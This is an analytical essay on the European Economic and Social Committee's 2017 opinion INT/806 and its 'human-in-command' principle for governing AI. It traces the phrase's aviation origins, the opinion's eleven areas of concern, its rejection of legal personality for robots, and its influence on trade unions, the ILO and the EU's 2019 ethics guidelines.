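# The European Economic and Social Committee's 2017 Human-in-Command Approach to AI

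## What is the human-in-command principle, and where did it come from?

Human in command is a principle for governing artificial intelligence (AI) under which people keep control of AI systems and decide whether, when and how to use them. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of the European Union, put the principle forward on 31 May 2017, when it adopted an opinion (INT/806) on the consequences of AI for the single market, production, consumption, employment and society. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Committee, drafted the opinion.

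The EESC lets organised interests advise on EU lawmaking. In 2017 it had 350 members, nominated by national governments and appointed by the Council of the EU for five-year terms. They sit in three groups, which represent employers, workers, and other interests such as farmers, consumers, small firms and environmental organisations. The European Commission, the Parliament and the Council must consult the Committee on many kinds of law, but they do not have to follow its advice.

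The EESC usually writes an opinion because it has been asked for one. Its *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), for instance, responds to a document that the Commission had sent it for comment. INT/806 was an own-initiative opinion, which the Committee adopts without being asked. An opinion of this kind cannot amend a bill, bind the Commission or give citizens a right they can enforce in court, but it lets the Committee choose when to speak. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Stix, 2021), the Commission did not publish its AI strategy until April 2018. In early 2017 the EESC therefore had no strategy to comment on, and had to speak before the Commission did if it wanted to address AI in general.

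Work on the opinion took a little over eight months. The dates and vote given here come from the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish edition of the opinion in the EU's Official Journal. According to that edition, the plenary assembly decided on 22 September 2016 to draw up an opinion, though the EESC's web page for *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) attributes the decision to the Bureau, the Committee's steering body. The section for the single market, production and consumption, one of the smaller bodies in which members work on drafts, approved Muller's text on 4 May 2017. The plenary adopted it on 31 May, with 159 votes for, 3 against and 14 abstentions. On the day of the vote, Perlongo (2017), in *Livestream*, a notice on the robotics site Robohub, expected members to disagree, above all about legal personality for robots. The vote shows little sign of disagreement, but it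 covered the whole text and included only about half the Committee's members, so it is a poor measure of what they thought of human in command in particular.

Muller was the rapporteur, the member who drafts an opinion and steers it to adoption. She sat in the Workers' Group, and Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* describes her as a former lawyer. Both facts are relevant to the opinion, since half of its uses of the phrase "human-in-command" concern people at work, and much of the rest of the text is about who is responsible for what a machine does.

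On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution with recommendations on civil law rules for robotics, which it later cited in *A comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). The resolution proposed looking into an "e-personality" for robots, which would make the robot itself liable for damage. The EESC opposed this. Meanwhile, much of the public discussion was about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across intellectual tasks. The Committee called that discussion important but complained that it was overshadowing the debate about AI already in use, such as systems that help assess mortgage applications. Forecasts about jobs varied widely. The EESC's press release *Artificial Intelligence* mentions estimates of losses over twenty years that range from 5% to 100%.

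### What the principle asks for

The phrase occurs in four paragraphs of the opinion, and it does not mean quite the same thing in each.

Paragraph 1.6, among the recommendations at the front, states the principle in general terms. In the Committee's own English wording, given in an EESC position paper (2019), people should develop AI responsibly, safely and usefully, while "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times".

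The language versions differ slightly on how much control people keep. In the Dutch text that the section approved, the EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), people "will retain" control in paragraph 1.6 but "will be able to" retain it in paragraph 3.42. The Polish text of the adopted opinion has "able to" in both places. This may only be a translator's choice, but someone who just has to be able to take control can leave a machine alone for most of the day, which a duty to exercise control the whole time would rule out. The weaker reading fits the rest of the opinion better, because the Committee welcomes AI for dangerous, dirty and boring work, and there would be little point in handing over a boring job if someone still had to steer the machine constantly.

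"Machines remain machines" is harder to interpret because the Committee never defines it. It most likely means that machines should not bear responsibility. That would fit both the refusal of legal personality and paragraph 3.6, where the Committee points out that AI systems contain no ethical values of their own and that people have to supply them.

In paragraphs 3.25 and 3.27, the Committee applies the principle to individual jobs. It argues for systems that complement workers instead of replacing them, and it wants workers to take part in developing those systems. The aim is for workers to keep enough autonomy and control (the text adds "human-in-command" in brackets here) and to have satisfaction and some pleasure in their work. In paragraph 3.27, the Committee applies the same idea to schooling, arguing that people need to learn from an early age how to deal with AI so that they can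 keep autonomy and control when they work alongside it.

The general version of the principle reappears in paragraph 3.42, in a discussion of superintelligence. The preceding paragraph cites the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI with general human abilities would mean the end of humanity, and mentions experts who want a "kill switch" or reset button for a runaway system. The EESC does not endorse the switch. It repeats that machines should remain machines and people should be able to keep control, then criticises the superintelligence debate. The principle is therefore applied to both a nurse's say over a scheduling program and humanity's control over a machine more intelligent than people. It is not obvious that one principle can cover both. A nurse with some training and a cooperative employer can probably get that say, but nobody in 2017 knew how to guarantee control over a superintelligence,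 and the paragraph offers no method.

Muller most clearly expressed the idea that people should decide whether to use AI at all, which is not explicit in any of the four paragraphs. She explained in the press release that being in command means deciding "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", as well as having technical control. Her examples included jobs, care and medical decisions, each of which people might or might not want to hand over.

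The text already contains the material for Muller's wider principle, though it doesn't use the label for it. In paragraph 3.12, the Committee wants someone to determine which decisions can be left to AI systems and which cannot, and when human intervention should be desirable or compulsory. In the Dutch version of paragraph 3.24, it insists that technology does not simply happen to us. Governments and social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations) can shape how AI enters the workplace, and they should think about what they want people to go on doing. Agence Europe later reported Muller's rule of thumb that the degree of risk should determine whether a human or a machine decides, with high-risk decisions left to humans.

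The human-in-command principle requires that people have the power to control a system while it runs, and to decide whether it should run at all and for what purpose.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The older terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" cover only the first of these demands. Human in the loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, while human on the loop means that a person monitors the system as it runs and can step in.

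Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. With a human in the loop, the software marks suspicious spots, a radiologist looks at every image, and no result leaves the department until the radiologist has accepted or changed it. With a human on the loop, the software sends out the clear results by itself. The radiologist checks a sample of them, monitors the overall figures, and can recall a result or halt the system if the figures look odd.

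In both versions the hospital is already using the software. Command starts earlier, when somebody has to decide whether the hospital wants the software, for which patients, whether it may ever clear a scan no doctor has seen, what to tell the patients, and what would be a reason to get rid of it. Command also continues afterwards, because the same people need to be able to change their minds.

A person can be in the loop without being in command. Suppose management bought the software over the radiologists' objections and set a quota that leaves a few seconds for each scan. The radiologists are still in the loop, since they can overrule the software on any image. But they had no say in whether to use it and have little say in how, so they are not in command by the standard of paragraph 3.25, which is about the worker's own autonomy.

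A hospital might run a careful trial, find that the software is very good at recognising healthy lungs, and let it clear low-risk scans unaided. Nobody would be in the loop for those scans, but the hospital may well still be in command if staff monitor the results and can withdraw the software the next day. In this respect the principle is more permissive than it sounds. Paragraph 3.12 leaves room for such an arrangement, since the Committee assumes that people can entrust some decisions to AI.

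The principle does not permit a choice that nobody can reverse. If the hospital lets its radiologists go and after five years has no one left who can read an X-ray, it still has the formal right to stop the software but no practical way to do so. If it freely chooses a system that the staff on duty cannot override in the middle of a shift, it meets the second demand but fails the first.

It is also unclear who the human is. In the hospital it could be the radiologist, the board, the health ministry or the patient. Muller's "us" in the press release sounds like society at large, the paragraphs on work mean the individual worker, and paragraph 1.6 refers only to "people". These interpretations can conflict. For example, a board that deliberately decides to buy the software is exercising command, but it may also be taking command away from its doctors.

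Other writers define these terms differently, which causes some confusion. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) uses "in the loop" to mean that the human keeps the primary authority to decide, which is more than a chance to intervene. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) uses it to mean human intervention at every stage of a system's life. The same catalog illustrates "human in command" with a driver who can take the wheel from an automated car to avoid a collision. That is a good example of control over a running system, but by the definitions above the driver is "on the loop". The example leaves out whether such cars should be on that road in the first place, a question Muller wanted "command" to include.

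### Where the phrase came from

The wording was in use in aviation decades before the EESC adopted it. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA, Billings (1991) listed first principles for the automated cockpit. The first was that the human operator must be in command.

Charles Billings wrote in response to aircraft accidents. In several of them, the automation had failed, or had worked as designed in the wrong circumstances, and the crew had not noticed. Before a crash at Detroit, for example, the pilots had apparently not checked that the aircraft was properly set up for take-off, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them did not work. The airlines' trade association had complained that nobody had a scientific philosophy for dividing tasks between machine and pilot, and Billings tried to supply one.

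Billings's report takes as its axiom that the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight, though people often credit him with an axiom of command. US regulations give the pilot almost unlimited authority to match that responsibility. The report reasons that to command, the pilot must be involved in the flight, and to be involved, the pilot must have information. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so the automation must behave predictably. Billings adds that machines should monitor the pilot too, since people also fail, and that each needs information about the other's intentions. He puts the human in command because automation breaks down, often in ways no one foresaw, and someone has to be able to notice and take over. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, later included a rule that designers should "place user in command", with Billings as its source.

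Even the second demand has a forerunner in Billings's report. He wanted designers to automate a function only for a good reason, and to ask first whether leaving it manual might keep the pilot more involved. That comes close to Muller's "if". But the report is written for people who design, buy and fly aircraft, and its test for automation is whether it makes flying safer. It does not mention that passengers or the public might simply prefer a human to do something.

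The loop terms have a different origin. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) traced "human in the loop" to American military research of the 1950s on aiming weapons, where the human was one component of a control system. Engineers wanted that component to behave as simply as possible, ideally like an amplifier. "Human on the loop" first appeared in print around 2000, and by 2011 writers were using it for people who monitored the planning of drone missions. Since a component does not give orders, it makes sense that those who wanted to put people in charge of machines chose a different word.

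Anderson and Fort write that the High-Level Expert Group, the 52 experts who advised the European Commission, appears to have coined or borrowed "human in command" as a term about AI in its 2019 ethics guidelines. In a footnote, they mention several online uses from as early as 2017, which they connect with the group's development. The EESC's opinion can't have come from that development, because the Official Journal published it on 31 August 2017 and Stix records that the group was formed on 14 June 2018, more than a year after the plenary vote. "Borrowed" is therefore more accurate than "coined" for the group's use of the term.

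It is unknown whether Muller borrowed the phrase from aviation. The opinion gives no source for it, and "in command" is common English with a long military history, so she could have come up with it without having heard of Billings. The EESC's claim to have brought the term into AI policy looks fairly strong, since Anderson and Fort found no earlier use in that field, although they searched by hand and could have missed one.

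In 2017 the Committee put the phrase to a new use, turning a rule for cockpit design into a demand on governments and employers that covered every kind of AI. With Muller's explanation, it also made the decision to use a machine at all a matter for public choice. But for most of the places where the EESC wanted to apply the principle, it didn't specify in its opinion who the human in command would be. Billings never had to ask that question, because US law had already named the pilot.

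## What did the opinion say about its eleven areas of concern?

In paragraph 1.5 of the opinion, the EESC listed eleven areas in which AI was creating challenges for society: ethics; safety; privacy; transparency and explainability; work; education and skills; inequality and inclusiveness; law and regulation; governance and democracy; warfare; and superintelligence. The body has twelve lettered headings because it adds one for norms, standards and infrastructure. The list probably omits that heading because it is about remedies rather than problems, although the EESC's press release announces eleven areas and names standards among them.

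The Committee asked for an ethical code, standards with matching certificates, and a say for workers in the systems they use, all of which would help put the human-in-command principle into practice. It also made requests, such as more research money and shared European data, that would make just as much sense without the principle.

### Ethics, safety and transparency

On ethics, the Committee asked how self-learning systems affect people's dignity, autonomy and freedom of choice. It noted that most AI developers were young white men, and argued that this builds cultural and gender disparities into the systems, partly because the systems learn from training data. Developers' lack of diversity and biased data are separate problems, since a diverse team can still train a hiring program on the records of a company that seldom hired women. The Committee wanted training data to be accurate, varied,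 deep enough and unbiased, but it made no proposal about whom AI developers should recruit.

The Committee's main request here was an ethical code for the development, deployment and use of AI, which would keep AI systems compatible with human dignity, integrity, freedom, privacy, diversity and human rights throughout their operation. Paragraph 3.6 calls for one global code, but Muller spoke of a pan-European one in the press release. The Committee did not specify who should write the code or what would happen to a company that broke it. It thought policymakers could not leave responsible AI to business, and it gave OpenAI as an example of what business was already doing. The code matters to human in command because it would cover use as well as design. For example, keeping a face-recognition system out of a school takes a rule about use, even if design rules have made the system accurate.

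The Committee distinguished between internal and external safety. A system is internally safe if it is soundly programmed, reliable, and able to withstand crashes and hackers. It is externally safe if people can safely use it in society, in unfamiliar, critical and unpredictable situations as well as normal ones. A delivery robot might run for a year without a fault and still be dangerous because it cannot respond safely to a child lying on the pavement in front of it. The Committee wanted every system to meet specific requirements for both kinds of safety before anyone put it into use. Policymakers, AI and safety specialists, companies and civil society organisations would set these requirements together.

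This rule is fairly strict, and it lets people decide whether a system runs at all. But the Committee didn't ask for a new test when a system has changed, and a test passed at release covers only the system as it was then. The Committee came close to identifying this gap when it asked how learning after release affects safety. It also wanted standards for checking systems, as well as for verifying and validating them, which may have been meant to include later checks.

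On transparency, the opinion gave the examples of policing guided by data analysis, mortgage applications and insurers' decisions about whom to cover. It said that users already found many such systems hard to understand, and that the makers increasingly did too. It described neural networks, which learn from examples and are loosely modelled on the brain, as often being "black boxes" whose decisions no existing method could explain. The Committee asked for systems that people can understand, check and explain, including in retrospect.

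Taken literally, those two statements would have ruled out many neural networks in 2017. Paragraph 3.12 also asks that someone determine which decisions people can leave to AI at all, which offers a way to avoid this. An opaque program could then sort holiday photos but not mortgage applicants. The Committee gave no test for deciding which decisions to leave to AI. Muller's later rule of thumb, that high-risk decisions belong to people, would supply one. Agence Europe reported a further condition, that a machine may take the other decisions only if a human can explain its reasons. Muller treated this as part of being "in command". That makes sense, because a bank that cannot tell why its software refuses people has no good way of judging whether to keep using it.

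### Standards and a European infrastructure

The Committee wanted new standards for assessing the safety, transparency, explainability and ethical values of AI systems. In the press release, Muller compared them to the norms "we now have for food and household appliances". The comparison works well for internal safety but less well for ethical values, because a laboratory can measure whether a kettle leaks current but has no similar way to measure dignity.

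European certificates and labels would show buyers which systems met the standards. The opinion's opening recommendations describe "responsible" European systems as already carrying them, but paragraph 3.17 only recommends looking into the possibility. Certificates would help the people who are supposed to be in command, such as a hospital board or a works council, who can rarely inspect a model themselves and would have some basis for refusing one.

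The Committee's request for a European AI infrastructure was mostly industrial policy. The infrastructure would consist of open-source learning environments that respect privacy, places to test AI in real conditions, and high-quality data for training. The Committee complained that only a few private companies had these resources, and that obstacles to testing in public spaces held back other uses of AI. It also expected the infrastructure to give Europe a competitive advantage. It did not argue that relying on a few suppliers would weaken human command of AI.

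The Committee also asked for money to research AI's social effects. Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, had three main pillars, and the Committee found that the one for societal challenges was getting less funding than the other two and that this funding was shrinking. It wanted research on AI's social effects to have an important place there, alongside funding for the inventions. Research Professional News led its report on the opinion with this request.

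### Work

The Committee took the idea of a second machine age from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and saw two differences from the first. Earlier machines mostly replaced muscle, while the new ones replace thinking, so they also affect well-educated people. AI also reaches almost every sector at once, so people who lose work in one industry will find it harder to get work in another.

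The Committee did not expect whole occupations to vanish. Most jobs are a mixture of tasks, and it thought AI was unlikely to take over everything one person does, though nearly everyone would see parts of their job automated. In the press release, Muller drew on a report by the consultancy McKinsey for the same view. People could still lose their jobs this way. If software takes over three-tenths of the work of each of ten clerks, no clerk's whole job has been automated, but the employer may decide that seven clerks are enough. The Committee seems to have seen this, because it wrote that the time saved could go to other tasks provided that governments and social partners worked to bring that about.

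The opinion also cautioned against relying on the promise of new jobs. It said that nobody could predict how many there would be, and that companies like Google and Facebook created enormous value with few employees. It warned that a growing number of flexible workers could end up doing badly paid "mini-tasks". Existing jobs could also get worse as employers tracked their staff more closely, algorithms handed out work with no human involved, and people lost skills they no longer practised.

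In response, the Committee asked the EU, national governments and social partners to work out together which sectors AI would affect, how much and how soon, and to invest in sectors it would hardly affect. It also asked for "co-creation", meaning that workers help develop the systems they will work with. This request makes "human in command" more concrete than any other in the opinion, because it identifies who should have a say and when. However, the Committee did not specify whether workers should be able to reject a system or only comment on it.

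A second limit is that paragraph 3.25 asks for co-creation of *complementary* systems, which help workers do their jobs. A program that times a warehouse worker's toilet breaks is not obviously complementary, so the request does not clearly cover the tracking and automatic allocation of work that the Committee had objected to two paragraphs earlier. For those, workers would have to rely on the Committee's more general call for governments and social partners to shape how AI enters the workplace.

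### Privacy, skills, inequality and democracy

The opinion treats four of the areas more briefly.

| Area | Problem | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Toys, cars, phones and household appliances send personal data to their makers, who may sell it on. AI can use such data to influence people's choices, and children are especially vulnerable. | Monitor whether EU data protection law really secures informed consent, and people's rights to see and correct their data. |
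| Education and skills | People need digital skills to keep up, but not everyone can or wants to become a programmer. | Teach everyone to work with AI from an early age, including its ethics, and fund skills that AI does not threaten. |
| Inequality and inclusiveness | Five American companies control most AI development, and the gains may go mainly to those who own the technology. | Keep AI accessible and its development open. Study an AI tax, an AI dividend, shared ownership between workers and employers, and a basic income. |
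| Governance and democracy | Algorithms that select news appear to narrow what people see and to divide them. There were signs that others had been used to influence voters. | Set standards for the transparency of algorithms, and use AI to involve citizens in government. |

The Committee's requests on inequality were cautious. It mentioned others' calls for taxes and dividends on AI but did not endorse any of them. It wanted research into whether such measures would hamper useful development. It did not ask for a new privacy law either. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation was not due to apply for almost another year, so there was little experience on which to base a new law.

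The Committee used the words "human-in-command" in only one of the four areas, education. The transparency standards it wanted for news and political algorithms would also serve the principle, since voters can hardly keep control over an influence they cannot detect.

### Robots as legal persons

Many of the Committee's requests to lawmakers were to review existing rules. STOA, the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, had listed 39 EU regulations, directives and other documents that might need changing because of robotics and AI, in fields from transport to energy. The Committee wanted the EU to start reviewing these quickly. It also thought regional rules would be insufficient and might even do harm, so it wanted the EU to lead work on a worldwide framework.

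The opinion firmly rejected legal personality, or "e-personality", for robots. This was one of several options in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the resolution to which the Committee was responding. According to the European Parliament's summary, the others included compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covered. Electronic personality was a long-term option for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) describes its aim as practical, giving victims someone to claim from when nobody could trace the damage to a particular human's fault.

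The Committee objected that manufacturers may lose their reason to prevent accidents if the robot becomes liable instead. Liability law compensates victims, but it also makes manufacturers careful because they have to pay for accidents. The Committee's concern is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost.

Suppose a company that makes robot lawnmowers could fit a €50 sensor that would prevent injuries costing an average of €80 per mower. If the company pays for injuries, it saves €30 per mower by fitting the sensor. If the mower itself is liable and a fund in its name pays, the company saves €50 by leaving the sensor out, and liability gives the mower no motive to prevent injuries.

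But somebody has to put money into the mower's fund. Fitting the sensor is again the cheaper choice if the company must refill the fund after every accident, but not if it pays in a fixed €20 per mower whatever happens. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* defends legal personality by arguing that it would mainly cap liability and would not necessarily change who bears the costs. But a cap would create moral hazard, since the company would have no reason to prevent damage above it. The Committee's argument therefore works against capped or flat-rate schemes, but it does not justify rejecting every form of legal personality, as the Committee did. Compulsory insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent damage if premiums do not rise with accidents, which the Committee did not discuss.

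Supporters of e-personality often compared it to the status of companies, which are legal persons without being human. Mady Delvaux, who drafted the Parliament's report, made the comparison in remarks published by Future Timeline (2017). The Committee replied that the comparison fails because a natural person is always ultimately liable with a company.

This is too strong as a statement of company law. In Austria, for example, only the corporation is in principle liable for its debts, with its own assets, according to USP's *Liability of decision-makers*, a page on a government portal for businesses. Directors become personally liable if they culpably fail to exercise due care. A company can therefore go bankrupt without any human having to pay what it still owes its victims.

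A weaker version of the reply is more convincing. A company acts through people who can lose their investment, their job or, if they are careless enough, their own money, but a robot has no such people inside it. The record of companies also gives some support to the Committee's other worry, that people would abuse the new legal form. *Robot as Legal Person* warns that electronic personality could hide those responsible and pass the risk to anyone who shares a space with the robot. It doubts that "piercing the corporate veil", in which courts hold the people behind a company liable, would be an adequate remedy.

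The Committee's disagreement with Delvaux was narrow and concerned self-learning robots. For robots already on the market, Delvaux mentioned strict liability as one option because the manufacturer is best placed to limit the damage, a reason the Committee could also have given. In a later interview, Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)*, Delvaux said that a robot "is and will remain a machine", which is nearly the Committee's own slogan. Self-learning robots are also the hardest case for the argument from deterrence, because a maker cannot easily design out behaviour that it could not foresee. Even so, a maker who has to pay for unforeseeable behaviour will think harder about whether to sell such a robot at all.

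Others objected to what legal personality would imply about robots. One critic quoted by Out-Law feared that giving it to something neither living nor conscious would demote humankind to the rank of a machine. The Committee's case did not depend on this argument, which is hard to reconcile with companies being legal persons. The Committee's reasoning would apply even to a conscious robot if the robot had no money and its maker did.

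Views have since moved towards the Committee's conclusion. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* recounts that 156 experts signed an open letter against the Parliament's idea, and *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* reports that by 2020 the Parliament itself saw "no need" for it. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person but that none should do so for now.

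Instead of e-personality, the Committee asked for a study of whether existing rules on product liability, strict liability and the victim's own fault were good enough, and what to do if they were not. Refusing personality keeps a human answerable for what a system does, but does not ensure that the human controls it.

### Warfare

The Committee welcomed the decision by the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to have experts discuss autonomous weapons in 2017. It also supported the call by Human Rights Watch and other organisations for a ban. Paragraph 1.14 states this support without reservation, but paragraph 3.39 adds that such a ban deserves serious study and consideration, which suggests that the Committee may not yet have accepted the proposal.

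The Committee thought a ban on weapons would not be enough and wanted the UN talks to cover the use of AI in cyberwarfare too, but gave no further argument. Including cyberwarfare is sensible, since an attack on a power grid can kill people without anyone firing a weapon. But a ban would be harder to enforce for cyberwarfare than for weapons, because attack software is easy to copy and hide. The Committee also wanted to keep AI out of the hands of people or regimes who would use it for terrorism, but did not say how.

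The Committee did not use the phrase "human-in-command" in this part of the opinion. But a ban would be the plainest application of the principle, because people would decide in advance not to let a machine do one particular thing, however well it could do it.

### Superintelligence and the watch for "game-changers"

The Committee distinguished narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from general AI, which could perform any intellectual task a human can. Recent progress had been in narrow AI. The Committee repeated Hawking's warning that general AI, once it existed, would develop too fast for people to keep up, without accepting or disputing it. It complained that the superintelligence debate, though important, drew attention away from systems already in use. It wanted a discussion that avoided both doom-mongering and extreme downplaying of the risks.

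There was a practical case for this, because in 2017 a government could deal with problems in mortgage software, but it was much less clear what it could do about a machine that nobody knew how to build. The Committee also addressed the more distant problem in paragraphs 5.1 to 5.3, where it asked policymakers, industry, social partners, consumers, academics and others to watch together for "game-changers" and keep an up-to-date list of them so that they could act in time.

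Technical game-changers would include striking leaps in ability that might signal the arrival of general AI. Social ones would include heavy job losses with no prospect of replacement jobs, dangerous situations, system failures and unexpected international developments. The responses could be policy, law, self-regulation or negotiation between employers and unions, and the Committee offered to organise the debate.

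Watching and waiting is a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty if the watchers can recognise the signal and someone is then obliged to act, but the plan ensured neither. The Committee did not define how large a leap would count, give any institution the duty to declare one, or decide in advance what would follow, such as a pause or a mandatory inspection. The plan also depended on the warning coming early. If Hawking was right about the speed of what comes after general AI, people would have to act on the leaps that precede it, when experts would probably still disagree about whether those leaps were warning signs.

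## How much did the opinion influence the EU's ethics guidelines, the AI Act and labour policy?

The opinion was not binding, so its influence depended on whether more powerful institutions chose to adopt any of its ideas. That is hard to establish, because by 2018 many people wanted ethical rules for AI, and the Commission could have got the idea for its own rules from almost any of them. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, mentions work on such rules in Denmark, Finland, Germany and the UK, and in Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai.

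A citation is stronger evidence of influence than this kind of resemblance, although institutions also cite each other out of courtesy. An unusual phrase that appears in both texts, such as "human-in-command", is stronger still, especially if someone who wrote the first text also worked on the second. Even then, the phrase may have reached the second text indirectly, through other sources.

### The Commission's 2018 strategy

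On 9 March 2018 three commissioners announced that the Commission would set up an expert group on AI. According to EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy*, Muller said this fully took on board what the EESC had asked for nine months earlier. He listed a pan-European ethical code, a European AI infrastructure, a check on whether existing laws were still suitable, and more innovation, especially for the common good, but not the human-in-command approach.

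In June 2018 Muller said the Commission had taken up her suggestions "almost 100%", and Agence Europe described the opinion as the basis of the Commission's April AI strategy. But on the same occasion Muller presented her rule about high-risk decisions and her demand for a human "in command" as ideas she still wanted to get into the texts. This suggests that the strategy did not already contain them, so her "almost 100%" is plausible for the EESC's general agenda but not for the human-in-command principle.

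The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), which set out the strategy, cites INT/806 by number. The citation is in a footnote to a sentence that mentions the Parliament's recommendations on robotics and adds that the EESC "has also issued an opinion on the topic". So the Commission knew of the opinion, but it didn't credit it with any particular idea. The EESC's web page for the opinion shows no reply from the Commission that would indicate which requests it had accepted.

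The Commission's passage on work is more closely connected to the opinion. The Commission wrote that AI "is not just imposed on society" and that governments, together with the social partners and civil society, should steer the process. The EESC had made much the same two points in paragraph 3.24. Calls for dialogue with the social partners are routine in Brussels, but the first point is less common, and it leads to the same conclusion in both texts. The Commission may well have taken this passage from the opinion.

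The Commission did not adopt the human-in-command principle in its strategy. The phrase does not appear in the chapter on ethics and law, where it would most naturally belong. In that chapter, the Commission wanted people to be able to understand AI systems, and wanted to consider when consumers should be told how to reach a human and get a decision checked. Both measures are useful once a system is running, but the Commission had already largely decided that AI should be used. It wanted AI "swiftly taken up" across the economy and thought the vast majority of European companies should adopt it.

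The Commission also had a stronger reason than the EESC's opinion to write a strategy. In October 2017 the European Council, made up of the heads of national governments, had invited it to propose a European approach to AI. The Commission would almost certainly have done so even if the EESC had never discussed AI.

### Trade unions and the ILO

Trade unions took up the principle more readily. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-industry unions, made "adopt a human-in-command approach" the fourth of its ten principles for ethical AI. It requires the development of AI to be responsible, safe and useful, machines to keep the legal status of tools, and legal persons to retain control over and responsibility for these machines at all times. The EESC had used the same three adjectives in the same order, followed by the same demand for control "at all times", which is too much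 overlap to be a coincidence.

UNI Global Union very probably borrowed from the EESC, whose rapporteur sat in its Workers' Group, but the date on UNI's *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) leaves some doubt. The date is given as 11.02.17, which is 2 November in the American order, five months after the EESC's vote. In the European order it is 11 February, more than three months before the vote, which would make the EESC the likely borrower. Other sources support November. Roger Clarke, who compared many sets of AI principles on a personal website, dated UNI's to December 2017, and OECD's *Ethical artificial intelligence* (2018) presented them on 24 January 2018. If UNI had published the principles in February, it would be odd for almost a year to pass before anyone noticed them.

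UNI changed "machines remain machines" to "machines keep the legal status of tools", which is clearer and confirms that at least one early reader took the slogan to be about responsibility. But companies are legal persons too, so an employer that controlled its own software would literally satisfy UNI's wording, regardless of what its staff thought. UNI can't have intended this, since it published the principles partly to teach managers and AI designers the importance of including workers. It also wanted workers to have access to the data that AI systems generate, and a right to an explanation when employers use AI to recruit, promote or dismiss people.

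In January 2019 the union industriAll Europe (2019), which represents workers in manufacturing, mining and energy, called for the human-in-command approach to be a basic principle of any future AI regulation. It said it was following the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the EESC. By the end of that year another union, UNI Europa (2019), favoured a "humans-in-command approach", which it defined as humans remaining in control of all technology. This definition leaves out Muller's "if, when and how".

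The principle also spread beyond Europe. In January 2019, *Work for a brighter future*, the report of the Global Commission on the Future of Work, recommended a "human-in-command" approach to technology as one of its ten recommendations. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, had set up the commission as an independent body. For AI, the commission took the approach to mean that people, not algorithms, should make the final decisions affecting work. The notes to the report's discussion of technology don't cite the EESC, but Philip Jennings, a former general secretary of UNI, was a member of the commission, so the phrase may have reached it through UNI.

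The ILO version is more precise than the EESC's because it identifies the decisions that people must keep, but it is also narrower. If a delivery company's software picks twenty couriers to dismiss and a manager signs the list, a human has taken the final decision, even though the couriers had no say in whether the company should use the software. The commission did want workers and managers to negotiate how work is designed, but as a separate demand, whereas the EESC had treated workers' involvement in developing a system as part of being in command.

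The EU has since made a rule similar to the ILO's binding for people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must take any decision to suspend or close their accounts. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Its similarity to the EESC's opinion doesn't show that the opinion influenced it. Couriers and drivers had been complaining for years about apps that locked them out, which gave lawmakers enough reason to act without the EESC.

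In June 2020, the ETUC and European employers' organisations signed a framework agreement on digitalisation that is closer to the opinion's wording, with a "human in control" principle for AI. The unions had already adopted the EESC's phrase "human in command" by then, so they are the most likely link between the two texts, although "in control" was also a common phrase.

### The 2019 ethics guidelines

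The EESC had good access to the High-Level Expert Group (HLEG), which wrote the EU's ethics guidelines. Muller was a member of the group. In June 2018, the month the group started work, the EESC and the Commission jointly held the first stakeholder summit on AI, as Wired-Gov reported.

The group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The first was human agency and oversight. On its page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the Commission gives three approaches to oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. The group defined them as follows:

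- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human on the loop:** a person can intervene while developers are designing the system, and can monitor it in operation. Taken literally, this doesn't include the power to step in once the system is running, which most people would expect it to.
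- **Human in command:** people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. They may decide not to use it, set how much discretion its human users have, or make sure that someone can override its decisions.

The third definition keeps much of what Muller meant in 2017. It covers effects on society as well as technical control, and it repeats her words "when and how". It also keeps her "if", but in a narrower form, because the choice not to use a system applies to "a particular situation", as when a doctor ignores a program for one unusual patient. The guidelines are less clear about whether anyone should ask if the hospital needs the program at all.

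The bigger change is that the guidelines made human-in-command one way of providing oversight, whereas the EESC had made it the overall demand. A company could follow the guidelines by putting a person in the loop, without considering the wider effects on society. The guidelines were also voluntary.

The phrase "human in command" entered the guidelines late in the drafting. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, mentions none of the final version's three approaches in its requirement for human oversight. It calls for more or earlier human intervention where a system has more impact on society, and for users to be free to depart from the system's recommendations. Other parts of the draft already contained some of the substance of "command". The draft gave consumers a right to decide whether to be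 subject to AI decisions, and a footnote added a right to decide "individually and collectively" how AI systems operate at work. The footnote is closer to what the EESC wanted for workers than anything in the final definition of human in command.

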